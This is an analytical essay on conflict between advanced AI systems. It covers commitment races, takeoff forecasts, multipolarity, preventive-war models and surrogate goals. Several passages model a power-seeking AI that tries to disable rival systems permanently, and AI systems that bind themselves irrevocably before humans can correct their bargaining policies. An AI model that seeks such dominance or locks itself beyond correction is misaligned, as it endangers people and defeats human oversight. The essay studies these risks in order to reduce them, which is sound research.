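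Secrecy could cause further delays. According to thezvi, one can argue from publicly released models alone that the rate of progress has stayed the same since 2024 apart from a single jump, and the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A rival government or company with only public information could therefore misjudge how much time it has to negotiate, and outside researchers could misjudge how much time they have to find a remedy.

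### Forecasts of what comes next

Forecasters had expected a smaller change. In 2025, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert said 20% and the median forecaster said 8%. METR's later estimate for Anthropic uses a different measure and covers only one company, so it doesn't settle whether growth will speed up that much, but it makes the 8% figure seem less plausible.

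Chan and colleagues published their paper in late September, before METR's assessment. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), they say that an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less, has not begun but that the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. They estimate that if nothing slows the process, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. They also list obstacles, including shortages of data and computing power, and training runs that last three months or more. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) adds that they think limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could prevent the explosion altogether.

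In the collision example, suppose that the stage in which two systems might bind themselves would take 50 weeks at the earlier pace of progress. With a one-week verification delay, the chance of a collision would be 4%. At twice that pace, the stage would take 25 weeks and the chance would be 8%. At ten times the pace, it would take five weeks and the chance would be 36%. The acceleration that METR estimates so far would therefore raise the risk only modestly, while the acceleration that Chan and colleagues think possible would raise it a great deal.

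The most aggressive forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, who gave commitment races their name. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's assessment in November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

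A forecast of when such a researcher arrives is mostly a forecast of when takeoff begins. How long takeoff lasts depends on whether the feedback loop keeps strengthening after people stop doing most of the work. Cotra points out that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Thezvi reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. One year of observed acceleration at one company is limited evidence for predicting a process that would quickly move beyond the conditions in which it was measured.

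Local opposition could also slow AI progress, even where the feedback loop is strong, if progress continues to depend on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A slowdown would give people more time to repair bargaining policies, but it could also prolong the rivalry between immature systems. In the example of the ten generations, extending the takeoff from 20 weeks to five years never raised the risk when the risk arose with each generation. When the risk depended on the time elapsed, the extension raised it from 4% to 10%, even though people learned from their mistakes.

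## Does it matter whether rival AI systems appear early or late?

A bad bargaining policy does little harm until its owner bargains with someone of similar strength. In *early multipolarity*, rivals of comparable power exist during takeoff. In *late multipolarity*, one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage and matures alone before meeting others as strong as itself. One actor could also stay dominant and never meet an equal.

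The lock-in argument looks most urgent if rival AI systems appear early, because if they appear late, the dominant actor may have centuries to think about bargaining before it has to bargain.

### Who would set the policy, and when?

| | Who sets the bargaining policy | Time to reflect first | Could today's work reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparable rivals during takeoff** | Developers, governments and early AI systems | Days to a few years | Yes, directly |
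| **One actor dominates, then meets rivals** | The mature actor, unless it bound itself earlier | Possibly centuries or more | Only through whatever survives from its early years |
| **One actor throughout** | That actor, though it has no equal to bargain with | No limit | Mainly by making the contest for dominance safer |

If rival AI systems exist during takeoff, the systems that bargain will be close descendants of current models, and the people instructing them may already work at AI companies or in governments. Work done today could influence these systems through their training data, their instructions and their developers' habits. These systems would also have the least time to reflect, and some of their policies might be unintended results of training.

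Under late multipolarity, rivals could come from inside or outside the dominant actor's own civilization. Inside it, a ruling coalition might split, the AI systems it runs might drift apart in their goals, or distant settlements might become independent. A settlement 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for the answer to a question it sent home, so it would have to make its own decisions. The dominant actor can prepare both sides of these internal disputes in advance, for instance by giving every departing settlement the same procedure for resolving conflicts and a way to check that the others still follow it. It can't do this for a civilization that developed independently, which might have a very different idea of fairness.

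An actor that stays dominant never uses its policy towards equals, but it has to become dominant first. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* imagines a nuclear-armed state that secretly tries to gain a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence. The other nuclear powers discover the project and make major threats, and the leading state agrees to join a multinational project instead. This scenario ends peacefully, but it involves the high-stakes bargaining that a single dominant actor was supposed to make unnecessary. In another of the paper's scenarios, a state gains the advantage and then uses its AI to give up its dominance.

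Some agreements are also possible only before anyone dominates. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which nobody makes deals in advance, one major power eventually pulls ahead, and the others end up with nothing because it is too late to negotiate. Earlier deals would avoid this, but the parties would miss whatever they might have learned by reflecting for longer. The weaker parties therefore have a reason to settle things early even where the eventual winner would be content to wait.

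### How close are today's rivals?

Today's leading developers are close together, at least on tests. The research organization Epoch AI calculates how long each model has led its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

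These figures somewhat exaggerate how often one company overtakes another, because a company can also overtake its own earlier model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, and it scores about three points higher. The index also can't separate models with very close scores. In Epoch AI's scores for mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each is more than ten points wide.

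Rival AI systems trail the leading ones by months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about eight points. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The mid-2026 scores fit this pattern, with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scoring about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025.

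If these gaps persisted into takeoff, several developers would have similar systems when binding commitments first became possible. But the index covers only models that Epoch could test, and a company's unreleased systems may be further ahead. More importantly, a company could lead on benchmarks without having the most power, because test scores don't measure how many chips it has to run its models on, whether its government has nuclear weapons, or whether anyone has let the models control something important.

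Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, offer a simple model of when a lead in time becomes dominance. They assume that the first power-seeking AI system will try to disable its potential rivals permanently as soon as it can. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system's development is behind the first's, and the other two terms are how long each system needs to plan and carry out its attack or defence. Suppose the second system is seven weeks behind and needs one week to defend itself. The first system becomes dominant if it can complete an attack in less than eight weeks. If the attack takes a year, even a 14-month lead in capabilities would be enough, but a seven-month lead would not be unless the defence took more than five months.

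Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the outcome. If time is measured in days, one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples has an average lag of 60 days, attacks that take about 6 days and defences that take about 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag is 15 days, attacks take about 30, and the chance of a single winner falls to 0.3%. Cybersecurity gives them some reason to think that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will work. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer.

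The length of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome in this model, because both systems take the same time to go through it. A faster takeoff makes dominance more likely only if it shortens attacks by more than it shortens the lag and the defence combined. The model leaves out leaders that choose not to attack and human governments that intervene. Epoch's figures aren't enough to determine which kind of multipolarity to expect, because the outcome also depends on attack and defence times, which nobody has measured because the systems don't exist yet.

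### Is a single dominant actor safest?

International relations scholars have argued for decades about which distributions of power are safest for states. Clifton therefore doubts the simple view that a single dominant actor makes conflict less likely, though he grants that it seems right at first.

He cites three works from that debate. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that having more great powers makes war less likely, partly because each must divide its attention among many others, leaving less for any one quarrel. Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that two superpowers are more stable, since each can watch the other closely and neither depends much on its allies. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in 1990 that when there are several powers, states may follow a reckless ally into war, as in 1914, or leave others to confront an aggressor, as in the 1930s, depending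 partly on whether they think attackers or defenders have the advantage.

The belief that a world of several powers is more dangerous for the United States than a world of two is still disputed. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* finds the assumptions behind a new two-sided contest with China questionable, and argues that accepting several powers would give American policymakers more choices.

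It isn't clear how well any of this applies to AI systems. Deutsch and Singer's argument depends on scarce attention, but an AI system that can copy itself could assign a separate copy to each rival. Waltz's argument may carry over better, since two systems have only each other to verify. In the collision model from earlier sections, having fewer systems also lowers the risk of collision. If *n* systems (*n* ≥ 2) contest the same resource, with a 100-day window and a ten-day verification delay, the chance that two or more commit blindly is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

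| Number of systems | Chance of a blind collision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out the main advantage of larger groups: the other systems can combine against one that makes extreme demands. A system that expects this has less reason to make such demands.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the opposite conclusion from the simple view because they are mainly concerned with whether humans keep any power. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side and could form coalitions with others, as small states do. They tentatively prefer the large population, but grant that humans might die as bystanders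 if the systems fought persistently.

This reasoning assumes that the systems' values vary independently. If all developers use similar training methods, the systems may all share human values or all lack them, and having more systems would add little protection. The friendly tenth would also have to reach agreements with the other nine tenths, so the case for many powers depends on how likely they are to bargain peacefully.

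Clifton leaves open which arrangement is least likely to lead to catastrophe. He also asks whether any policy could concentrate or spread AI capabilities without serious side effects such as an arms race. Trying to produce a single dominant actor might cause conflict, even if having one would be safest.

### Would a mature actor have time to think?

The argument for worrying less about late multipolarity is that a dominant actor initially faces no pressure from rivals. It can spend centuries studying bargaining, test its ideas in simulations and postpone every binding commitment until it has finished. It can also adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments, which is easier without an opponent waiting for an answer.

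This is a good argument, but it assumes that the actor has not committed to a policy by the time it becomes dominant. Unless its lead was enormous from the start, it will have had rivals before then. It might have committed irrevocably to punishing any challenger severely, and that commitment could outlast those rivals. Its early training may also have given it attitudes to decision theory that centuries of further thought would not correct. Late multipolarity often begins as early multipolarity, and would normally do so if leads were weeks or months long.

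Kokotajlo's objection goes further because it would apply even to an actor that never had a rival. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the order in which agents learn about each other matters, not chronological order.

Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing an inheritance. On Monday, Anna irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 60% and posts Ben a letter to tell him. If he reads it before deciding what to demand, he has to work around her commitment. But if he hasn't opened it by Friday and makes the same commitment himself, their commitments clash. Committing four days earlier doesn't help Anna, because Ben didn't know about her commitment when he made his. Two AI systems could clash in the same way if they made their commitments a thousand years apart and met long afterwards.

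If Ben knows Anna well enough, he might also work out what she will demand without any letter. Anna then gains by being someone who would insist on 60%, even before she tells him anything, and she loses if he predicts that she will wait and see. Kokotajlo thinks powerful AI systems might reason about one another this way even if they have never been in contact.

Time to think then has drawbacks as well as benefits. As a mature actor studies what rivals elsewhere would do, it discovers some of their commitments. If it is a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, it will adapt to each one. It may therefore prefer to bind itself before studying its rivals, perhaps in its first weeks, and so give up the centuries of reflection that late multipolarity seemed to offer. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is especially strong if many others are observing the agent's thoughts and acting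 on them, since it then can't bluff.

He concludes that an AI system with human values might end up fighting other value systems "across the multiverse", and that people would then wish they had built a paperclip maximizer, an AI that cares only about making paperclips. He doesn't explain why, but presumably an enemy would attack what humans care about if the system had human values, but could threaten a paperclip maximizer only by reducing the number of paperclips.

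### The assumptions behind bargaining without contact

Researchers call agreements between agents that cannot communicate *acausal trade*. Each agent does something the other wants because it predicts the other will do the same. Acausal threats would work similarly, and both ideas are controversial. Kokotajlo writes only that commitment races might be a big problem, "especially if acausal trade turns out to be a real thing".

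The objection holds only if agents can predict one another in some detail. An agent must work out what a particular kind of rival would commit to, not just that other civilizations probably exist. It has never observed such a rival, and there may be countless possible rivals with conflicting demands. If it can't tell which of them are real or common, it has no definite commitment to adapt to.

It also requires a view of rational choice on which Anna treats being predicted by Ben as a reason to become more demanding. A causal decision theorist would accept this only if her choice can still influence the prediction, which rules out predictions made by a civilization she can never affect. An evidential decision theorist might accept it even in that case.

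The rival must also be willing to give in. If it ignores commitments that others made in order to exploit it, Anna gains nothing by being predictable. DiGiovanni speculates that advanced AI systems could base their responses on how a commitment came about, including the beliefs and decision theory behind it. A system could then refuse to give in to a demand that it recognized as an attempt to commit first.

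Even if all of this holds, an actor might keep most of its time for reflection by not looking at its rivals' commitments until it has made its own, as the April 2025 post on commitment races proposed. But the actor may already be able to predict from a general theory of bargaining what other intelligent agents would do.

Suppose an actor must choose between making a crude commitment now and reflecting first, and take some invented numbers. If distant rivals can predict the actor, committing now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 40, because the rivals will take advantage of the wait. If they can't, waiting is worth 50 and committing now is worth 42 on average, because a crude commitment risks a needless clash when they meet. On these numbers, committing now is better only if the actor thinks there is more than a 29% chance that rivals can predict it. At 5%, waiting is worth about 49.5 and committing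 about 43.

For someone who rejects bargaining without contact, most of Kokotajlo's objection to late multipolarity disappears. The order of learning still matters, but agents learn about each other only through physical evidence, such as a message or the visible effects of a distant civilization's industry. A dominant actor can reflect until such evidence is likely to arrive, but it would need a policy ready by then because its rival's first message might be a demand. Waiting too long is also risky for a reason that doesn't depend on acausal reasoning. DiGiovanni says that if SPIs are harder to arrange once one side has committed, an agent could lose the chance of one simply by moving second.

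An AI system's beliefs also matter, even if they are false. If an early system mistakenly thinks that distant minds are predicting it, it has the same reason to commit quickly as if they really were. The commitment would bring it no advantage and would still bind it when it eventually met a rival.

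## Could early commitments prevent conflict?

The lock-in argument treats the ability to commit as a danger, but scholars of war more often see the inability to commit as the problem. One of Fearon's three explanations of why rational parties fight is that they cannot credibly promise to keep a peaceful bargain. If that is right, AI systems that become able to make binding commitments too late could end up in wars that an earlier promise would have prevented.

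Fearon also explains some wars by the indivisibility of the prize. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that this is a commitment problem too, because the parties could draw lots, as in the earlier example, if they trusted the loser to honour the draw. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. That leaves private information and the inability to commit as the two broad explanations of war.

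### Wars that a binding promise could prevent

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

Suppose that each of two sides wins 70% of the time if it strikes first, and that each side's losses from war equal 15% of the prize. Striking first is then worth 55% of the prize, so neither side will keep the peace for less than that, and no division gives both sides that much. A promise not to strike first, if both could verify it, would make peace possible again. Fearon doubts that leaders often face a case this extreme. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

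A concession can also make the side that receives it more powerful. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. A war followed, which Fearon says both sides wanted to avoid. Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if the parties can't transfer the source of power in small enough steps. AI systems bargaining over computing power could transfer computer chips a few at a time, which should help. Software that makes an attack possible is harder to hand over gradually.

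Powell adds a case in which keeping the peace is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if both states are very patient, at least one prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on arms. If war would destroy 20% and arms take 25%, at least one state would rather fight. A verified agreement that cut arms spending to 10% could remove that reason for war.

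### Why a declining side may attack now

For AI, the most important case is a shift in power. A side that expects to grow weaker may fight while it still has a good chance of winning, because the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise restraint later. A simplified model combining features of Fearon's and Powell's gives the exact condition under which this happens.

Two sides divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. They value a benefit received next period at a fraction *δ* of what it would be worth now, so a permanent flow of 1 is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) today. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole flow permanently, but the war destroys a share *w* of it. The declining side would win with probability *p* now, and with probability *p* − *Δ* from the next period on.

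If the declining side fights now, it can expect

*p*(1 − *w*)/(1 − *δ*).

If it waits, the most it can receive in the current period is the entire flow, 1. After that, the rising side will concede only as much as the declining side could then get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *δ*(*p* − *Δ*)(1 − *w*)/(1 − *δ*).

The declining side fights if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

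*δΔ*(1 − *w*) > (1 − *δ*)(1 − *p*(1 − *w*)).

The left side is what the declining party will lose by being weaker later, and the right side is the most the rising party can give it now in compensation.

If *p* is 0.6, *w* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.9, the declining side fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than about 7 percentage points. Suppose it will fall by 10 points. War now is then worth 4.8 to the declining side, and waiting is worth at most 4.6. A permanent equal division would give each side 5, so both would prefer it to war, from which the rising side can expect only 3.2. But from the second period on, the rising side could keep the peace by conceding 0.4 per period, so it would have no reason to continue conceding 0.5.

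The 7-point threshold depends heavily on which side gains from peace after the shift. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands, so it keeps what both sides save by not fighting. Powell lets the declining side make the offers and keep those savings, which adds *δw* to the right side of the condition.

| Who keeps the savings from peace | Fall that leads to war if *δ* is 0.9 | Fall that leads to war as *δ* approaches 1 |
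|---|---|---|
| Rising side | About 7 points | Almost any fall |
| Declining side | About 32 points | About 25 points |

An AI project that could present its rivals with a fait accompli would resemble Fearon's rising side, and even a small expected shift in power could be dangerous. If its rivals could still set the terms, peace would be much more robust.

A fast takeoff could provoke an attack that a gradual one would not, even if both ended with the same balance of power. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 30%. If the rising side keeps the savings, a fall of 5 points per period never leads to war, because the rising side can compensate its rival at each step. A fall of all 30 points in one period does lead to war. If the declining side keeps the savings, a sudden fall of 30 points would not lead it to attack, but a slightly larger one would.

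The rising side has to make a binding promise of restraint before power shifts. If it can bind itself only one period later, either the war has already started or the rising side has become too strong to want the bargain.

### Other ways to prevent a preventive war

The declining side could also remove its reason to attack. Fearon notes that its bargaining position would not deteriorate if the declining side could commit to fight later instead of accepting worse terms. In the example, it might bind itself to go to war in the second period unless it kept receiving half of the benefits. The rising side would prefer 5 to fighting a war, so it would agree.

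This remedy relies on a *demand-making commitment*, which binds an agent to refuse anything less than a certain amount. A promise of restraint is a *cooperative commitment*, which binds an agent to do something the other side wants. Demand-making commitments can sometimes keep the peace, but only if the other side learns of them before making an incompatible commitment of its own. If the rising side had already bound itself to demand 60%, the declining side's commitment to demand at least half would cause a war. Cooperative commitments don't conflict like this, since two promises of restraint are compatible even if neither side knows about the other's.

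The rising side may also do better by limiting its own growth. Fearon points to the European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this reasoning to a possible war between AI systems and humanity. He expects unusually severe shifts in power because AI capabilities may jump suddenly and AI systems may improve themselves, so he proposes a cap on increases in capability. In the simplified model, a cap that kept the shift below 7 points per period would prevent war without any promise about how to divide the benefits. It would still require a promise not to exceed the cap, and rivals would need some way to check compliance.

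It is uncertain how often these motives cause wars. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon's account of 1914 is more cautious. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia. Their fear made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause one by itself. The same could be true of AI rivals that know little about each other's systems. Better commitments would then remove only part of the danger.

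### Dividing the future before anyone knows who will win

Forethought makes a related case for agreements between great powers before advanced AI changes the balance between them. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will fall back to 1.

Suppose both countries have logarithmic utility, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them. With base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units give a utility of 4 and 1 unit gives 0, so the gamble has an average utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each country 5,000 units, 50 times as much.

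The result depends on how the parties value resources. If utility rises with the square root of resources instead, the gamble is worth about 2,550 units. If utility rises in direct proportion to resources, the gamble is worth 5,000.5, and the equal split brings no gain. AI systems that wanted as many resources as possible might be close to this second case. They would still gain from a split that avoided a costly contest. If the contest destroyed a fifth of the winner's prize, for example, the gamble would be worth about 4,000.

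Forethought measures the gain from a deal by adding up the guaranteed amounts that would satisfy each side and subtracting them from the total. With logarithmic utility, the gain shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win:

| Leading side's chance of winning | Units left after satisfying both sides |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | About 6,020 |
| 95% | About 3,690 |
| 99% | About 880 |

Both sides would accept an equal split as long as the leading side's chance of winning is below about 92%. Above that, a deal is still possible in principle, but it has to favour the leader.

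The gain from a deal shrinks, on average, as uncertainty about who will win resolves, so a trailing side has reason to settle early even if its chances might improve later. Forethought proves this for parties that share the same information and update their beliefs correctly. Suppose the leader now has an 80% chance of winning, and news is about to change that to either 99% or 61%, with equal probability. The gain from a deal is about 8,400 units today. After the news, it will be about 880 if the leader's chance rises to 99% and about 9,690 if it falls to 61%, for an average of roughly 5,280. The leader may want to wait for a larger share, but the trailing side can offer it enough to settle now.

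The proof leaves out anything the parties might learn about writing a better agreement, and it assumes the agreement will hold. A country that becomes confident it could take nearly everything has a strong reason to break the deal, and sanctions or a damaged reputation may no longer deter it. An early agreement to share resources therefore has the same problem as the rising side's promise in Powell's account.

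### How such agreements might hold

Forethought suggests several ways to enforce an agreement. For example, the two countries could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, so that neither ever gets far enough ahead to break away. This would work only if each could observe the other's strength and no single violation were decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked on a similar principle by limiting defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. But a country might be able to secretly build technology that gives it a decisive advantage.

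Each country could also bind itself through its own AI systems, which could automatically retaliate if the other side violated the agreement or penalize their own side if it did. Each country would then need to verify that the other's system worked that way. Automatic retaliation is also dangerous, like any rigid threat, because the system might misclassify an accident as a violation.

The countries could instead jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, a force that powerful would have been too tempting to capture. Forethought thinks AI systems designed by both sides might resist tampering better than human commanders, though it acknowledges leaders may find this too strange to trust. A slower alternative is to merge some functions, as European states did with trade and currency, until conflict would hurt both sides badly. Forethought is unsure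 whether any of this would work, but is "more hopeful than not".

### Deciding before one is ready

Even an enforceable agreement may be unwise. Forethought worries that a party may later realize its reasoning was flawed from the start, which is more serious than the ordinary regret of losing a gamble. Its example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government distributed vouchers for shares of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People might similarly give away claims to future resources before they understand what those resources are worth.

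This is the lock-in worry again, applied to peaceful agreements. Forethought's answer is to limit the damage that a bad agreement can do.

One safeguard is to give the agreement an expiry date. Two powers could agree on the resources they expect to use over the next 20 years and promise to negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But the stronger side will get better terms at renewal, so both have a reason to race to become stronger as the date approaches, and the first agreement may collapse early as a result.

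The parties could also agree that a later AI model may void the deal if it finds that one of them seriously misjudged the terms. This works only if the model can distinguish a real mistake from regret at losing. Between great powers, if the stronger side can influence the model or refuse to accept its decision, the clause also gives that side a way out exactly when the agreement matters most.

A cap may be more robust. Forethought suggests that in private deals, nobody should be able to stake more than perhaps 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Great powers might lose little by adopting a similar limit. Suppose the two countries in the earlier gamble agree to share only 1,000 of the 10,000 units equally. The winner ends up with 9,500 and the loser with 501. With logarithmic utility, that prospect is worth about 2,180 guaranteed units to each country, compared with 100 without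 a deal. Sharing a tenth of the resources therefore gives them a large part of the benefit of an equal split. The winner also has less reason to break the agreement than under an equal split, and gives up only 500 units if the agreement turns out to be a mistake.

### How a surrogate goal redirects a threat

Safe Pareto improvements take a different approach. They leave the parties' demands as they were and make it less harmful when bargaining fails.

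Suppose an AI system, Alice, runs a power grid that is worth 50 to her. Another system, Bob, threatens to wreck it unless she gives him computing power worth 20. Bob would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. Alice gives in to such threats 80% of the time.

Alice could build a worthless monument as a surrogate goal and design a successor that cares about it as much as about the grid. If Bob can demolish the monument for 4.9, he will prefer to threaten it rather than the grid, as long as the successor gives in just as often. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Bob and to Alice, using her original values and ignoring the cost of building the monument.

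| Outcome | Bob threatens the grid | Bob threatens the monument |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's side gives in (80%) | Alice −20, Bob 20 | Alice −20, Bob 20 |
| Alice's side refuses and Bob carries out the threat (20%) | Alice −50, Bob −5 | Alice 0, Bob −4.9 |
| Average | Alice −26, Bob 15 | Alice −16, Bob 15.02 |

Both do better, and would as long as the rate of giving in were below 100%. As with token games, Alice and Bob don't have to agree on what is fair.

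The successor must respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to threats against the monument only 70% of the time, Bob would average about 12.5 from making them and would go back to threatening the grid. If it gave in to them more often than to threats against the grid, it would invite more threats. DiGiovanni calls this property *concession equivalence* and notes that an agent can have it without changing its preferences in general. If Bob isn't sure that the successor really cares about the monument, Alice can compensate him for the risk by choosing something he would lose even less by attacking.

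According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea. DiGiovanni suggests single combat as a possible historical precedent, since two champions could settle a dispute that would otherwise have killed the soldiers of two armies, though he sees important differences.

### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

Suppose Alice decides how to respond to threats before she has built her successor. She expects Bob to threaten the monument, which she doesn't care about. She would lose nothing by refusing and 20 by giving in, so she binds her successor always to refuse. Bob can foresee this. He would lose 4.9 by threatening the monument, so he threatens the grid instead, and the surrogate goal doesn't protect it.

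If the successor acquires the surrogate goal before choosing its own policy, it has as much to lose from an attack on the monument as from an attack on the grid, so it has no reason to treat the two threats differently. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni considers this arguable, and more likely if rivals insist on foreknowledge independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made had it known its rival would stay out of the SPI.

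That condition can fail even before the surrogate goal exists. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's warning about someone who plans to let an AI manage their resources in 20 years, but makes many decisions differently until then because they expect to use surrogate goals.

### Would agents agree to take part?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes all agents better off if they all use it, but each agent still needs a reason to join, and incentive lock-out removes that reason.

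DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause saying that if the other side has a similar clause and bargaining fails, both will try to take control without using doomsday devices. Their demands would stay the same, but a failure to agree would be less destructive.

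Because such a clause works like insurance, the first agent should join only if its rival won't demand more in response. But other agents that refuse to take part might still treat the first agent more aggressively because they know it uses SPIs. Two agents that both want an SPI may also want different ones. If one proposed a contest without doomsday devices and the other proposed a simulated war, their proposals would not match, and the device would still go off.

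The 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describes conditions under which agents would avoid all these problems. Its solution leaves each agent at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the example, the first agent would be guaranteed at least the equivalent of 20%, and the second at least the equivalent of 50%. Since neither agent offers the other anything better than a full concession, a stubborn rival gains nothing by making negotiations fail.

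DiGiovanni's agenda describes several limitations of this result. The paper assumes that agents commit independently, but a real agent might announce its commitment first to influence the others. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, though he wants to check it more carefully. The paper also assumes that agents don't expect to be punished for taking part. That may be wrong if rivals base their demands on something as crude as whether an agent uses SPIs at all. Finally, one of the paper's algorithms offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He thinks the fix is straightforward but has not confirmed it.

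The hardest assumption to meet may be that agents can verify how their rivals would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni lists as an open question whether a surrogate goal might avoid this requirement, since Bob would only have to check that Alice's successor had the new goal and full authority to bargain. No one can reliably check an AI system's goals today, so a surrogate goal may only replace one difficult verification problem with another.

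### Which commitments should come early?

A commitment is a good candidate for early adoption if its benefits depend on a situation that will soon disappear, and if a mistake would do little harm or could be reversed. Promises of restraint during a shift in power meet the first condition because they are useless afterwards. So do agreements to share resources that are made while the winner is still unknown. A cap or an expiry date can limit the harm from a mistake, but an expiry date in the middle of the expected shift is a poor choice, since the declining side would then have the same reason to attack before that date.

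The two sides should also agree early on fallback procedures like those Clifton suggests. They can do this without revealing or giving up their preferred divisions, and they can improve the procedures later.

It is better to make rigid demands late, if at all. Waiting gives a system time to learn what its rivals have committed to and whether its idea of fairness is widely shared. A weaker party that needs a believable threat to avoid losing everything is an exception, but it should be able to prove promptly that the threat is real. The parties should also wait to divide all future resources permanently, because they can get much of the benefit from sharing a small part.

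Surrogate goals are harder to time. They may have to precede every other bargaining commitment, but researchers don't know whether rivals would respond to them as intended. Developers who are unsure could postpone their other commitments rather than rush to adopt a surrogate goal. They could then still adopt the surrogate goal first once the theory improves, provided they don't start bargaining more aggressively in the meantime. Waiting puts them at a disadvantage if a rival is about to commit, or if a shift in power leaves little time to make commitments.

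## How urgent is work on AI conflict now?

People who work on AI conflict could be working on something else, so the mere possibility of lock-in doesn't make the work urgent. The value of acting now depends on how likely a scenario is and how likely an AI system in that scenario is to commit irrevocably before anyone corrects its bargaining policy. It also depends on how likely present work is to change that policy, how large a loss a better policy would avert, and how much of the improvement later work would achieve anyway.

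### A calculation with invented numbers

Nobody has measured these quantities, but invented values show how they interact. A scenario's contribution to the overall risk of lock-in is its probability multiplied by the chance that, in that scenario, binding comes before correction.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance that binding precedes correction | Contribution to lock-in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
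| Fast takeoff with rivals | 15% | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Gradual takeoff with rivals | 50% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| One leader | 35% | 0.1 | 0.035 |

A fast takeoff with rivals is the least likely scenario here, but it contributes the most, 0.09 of the total of 0.2. So someone who thinks such a takeoff is unlikely may still have good reason to prepare for it.

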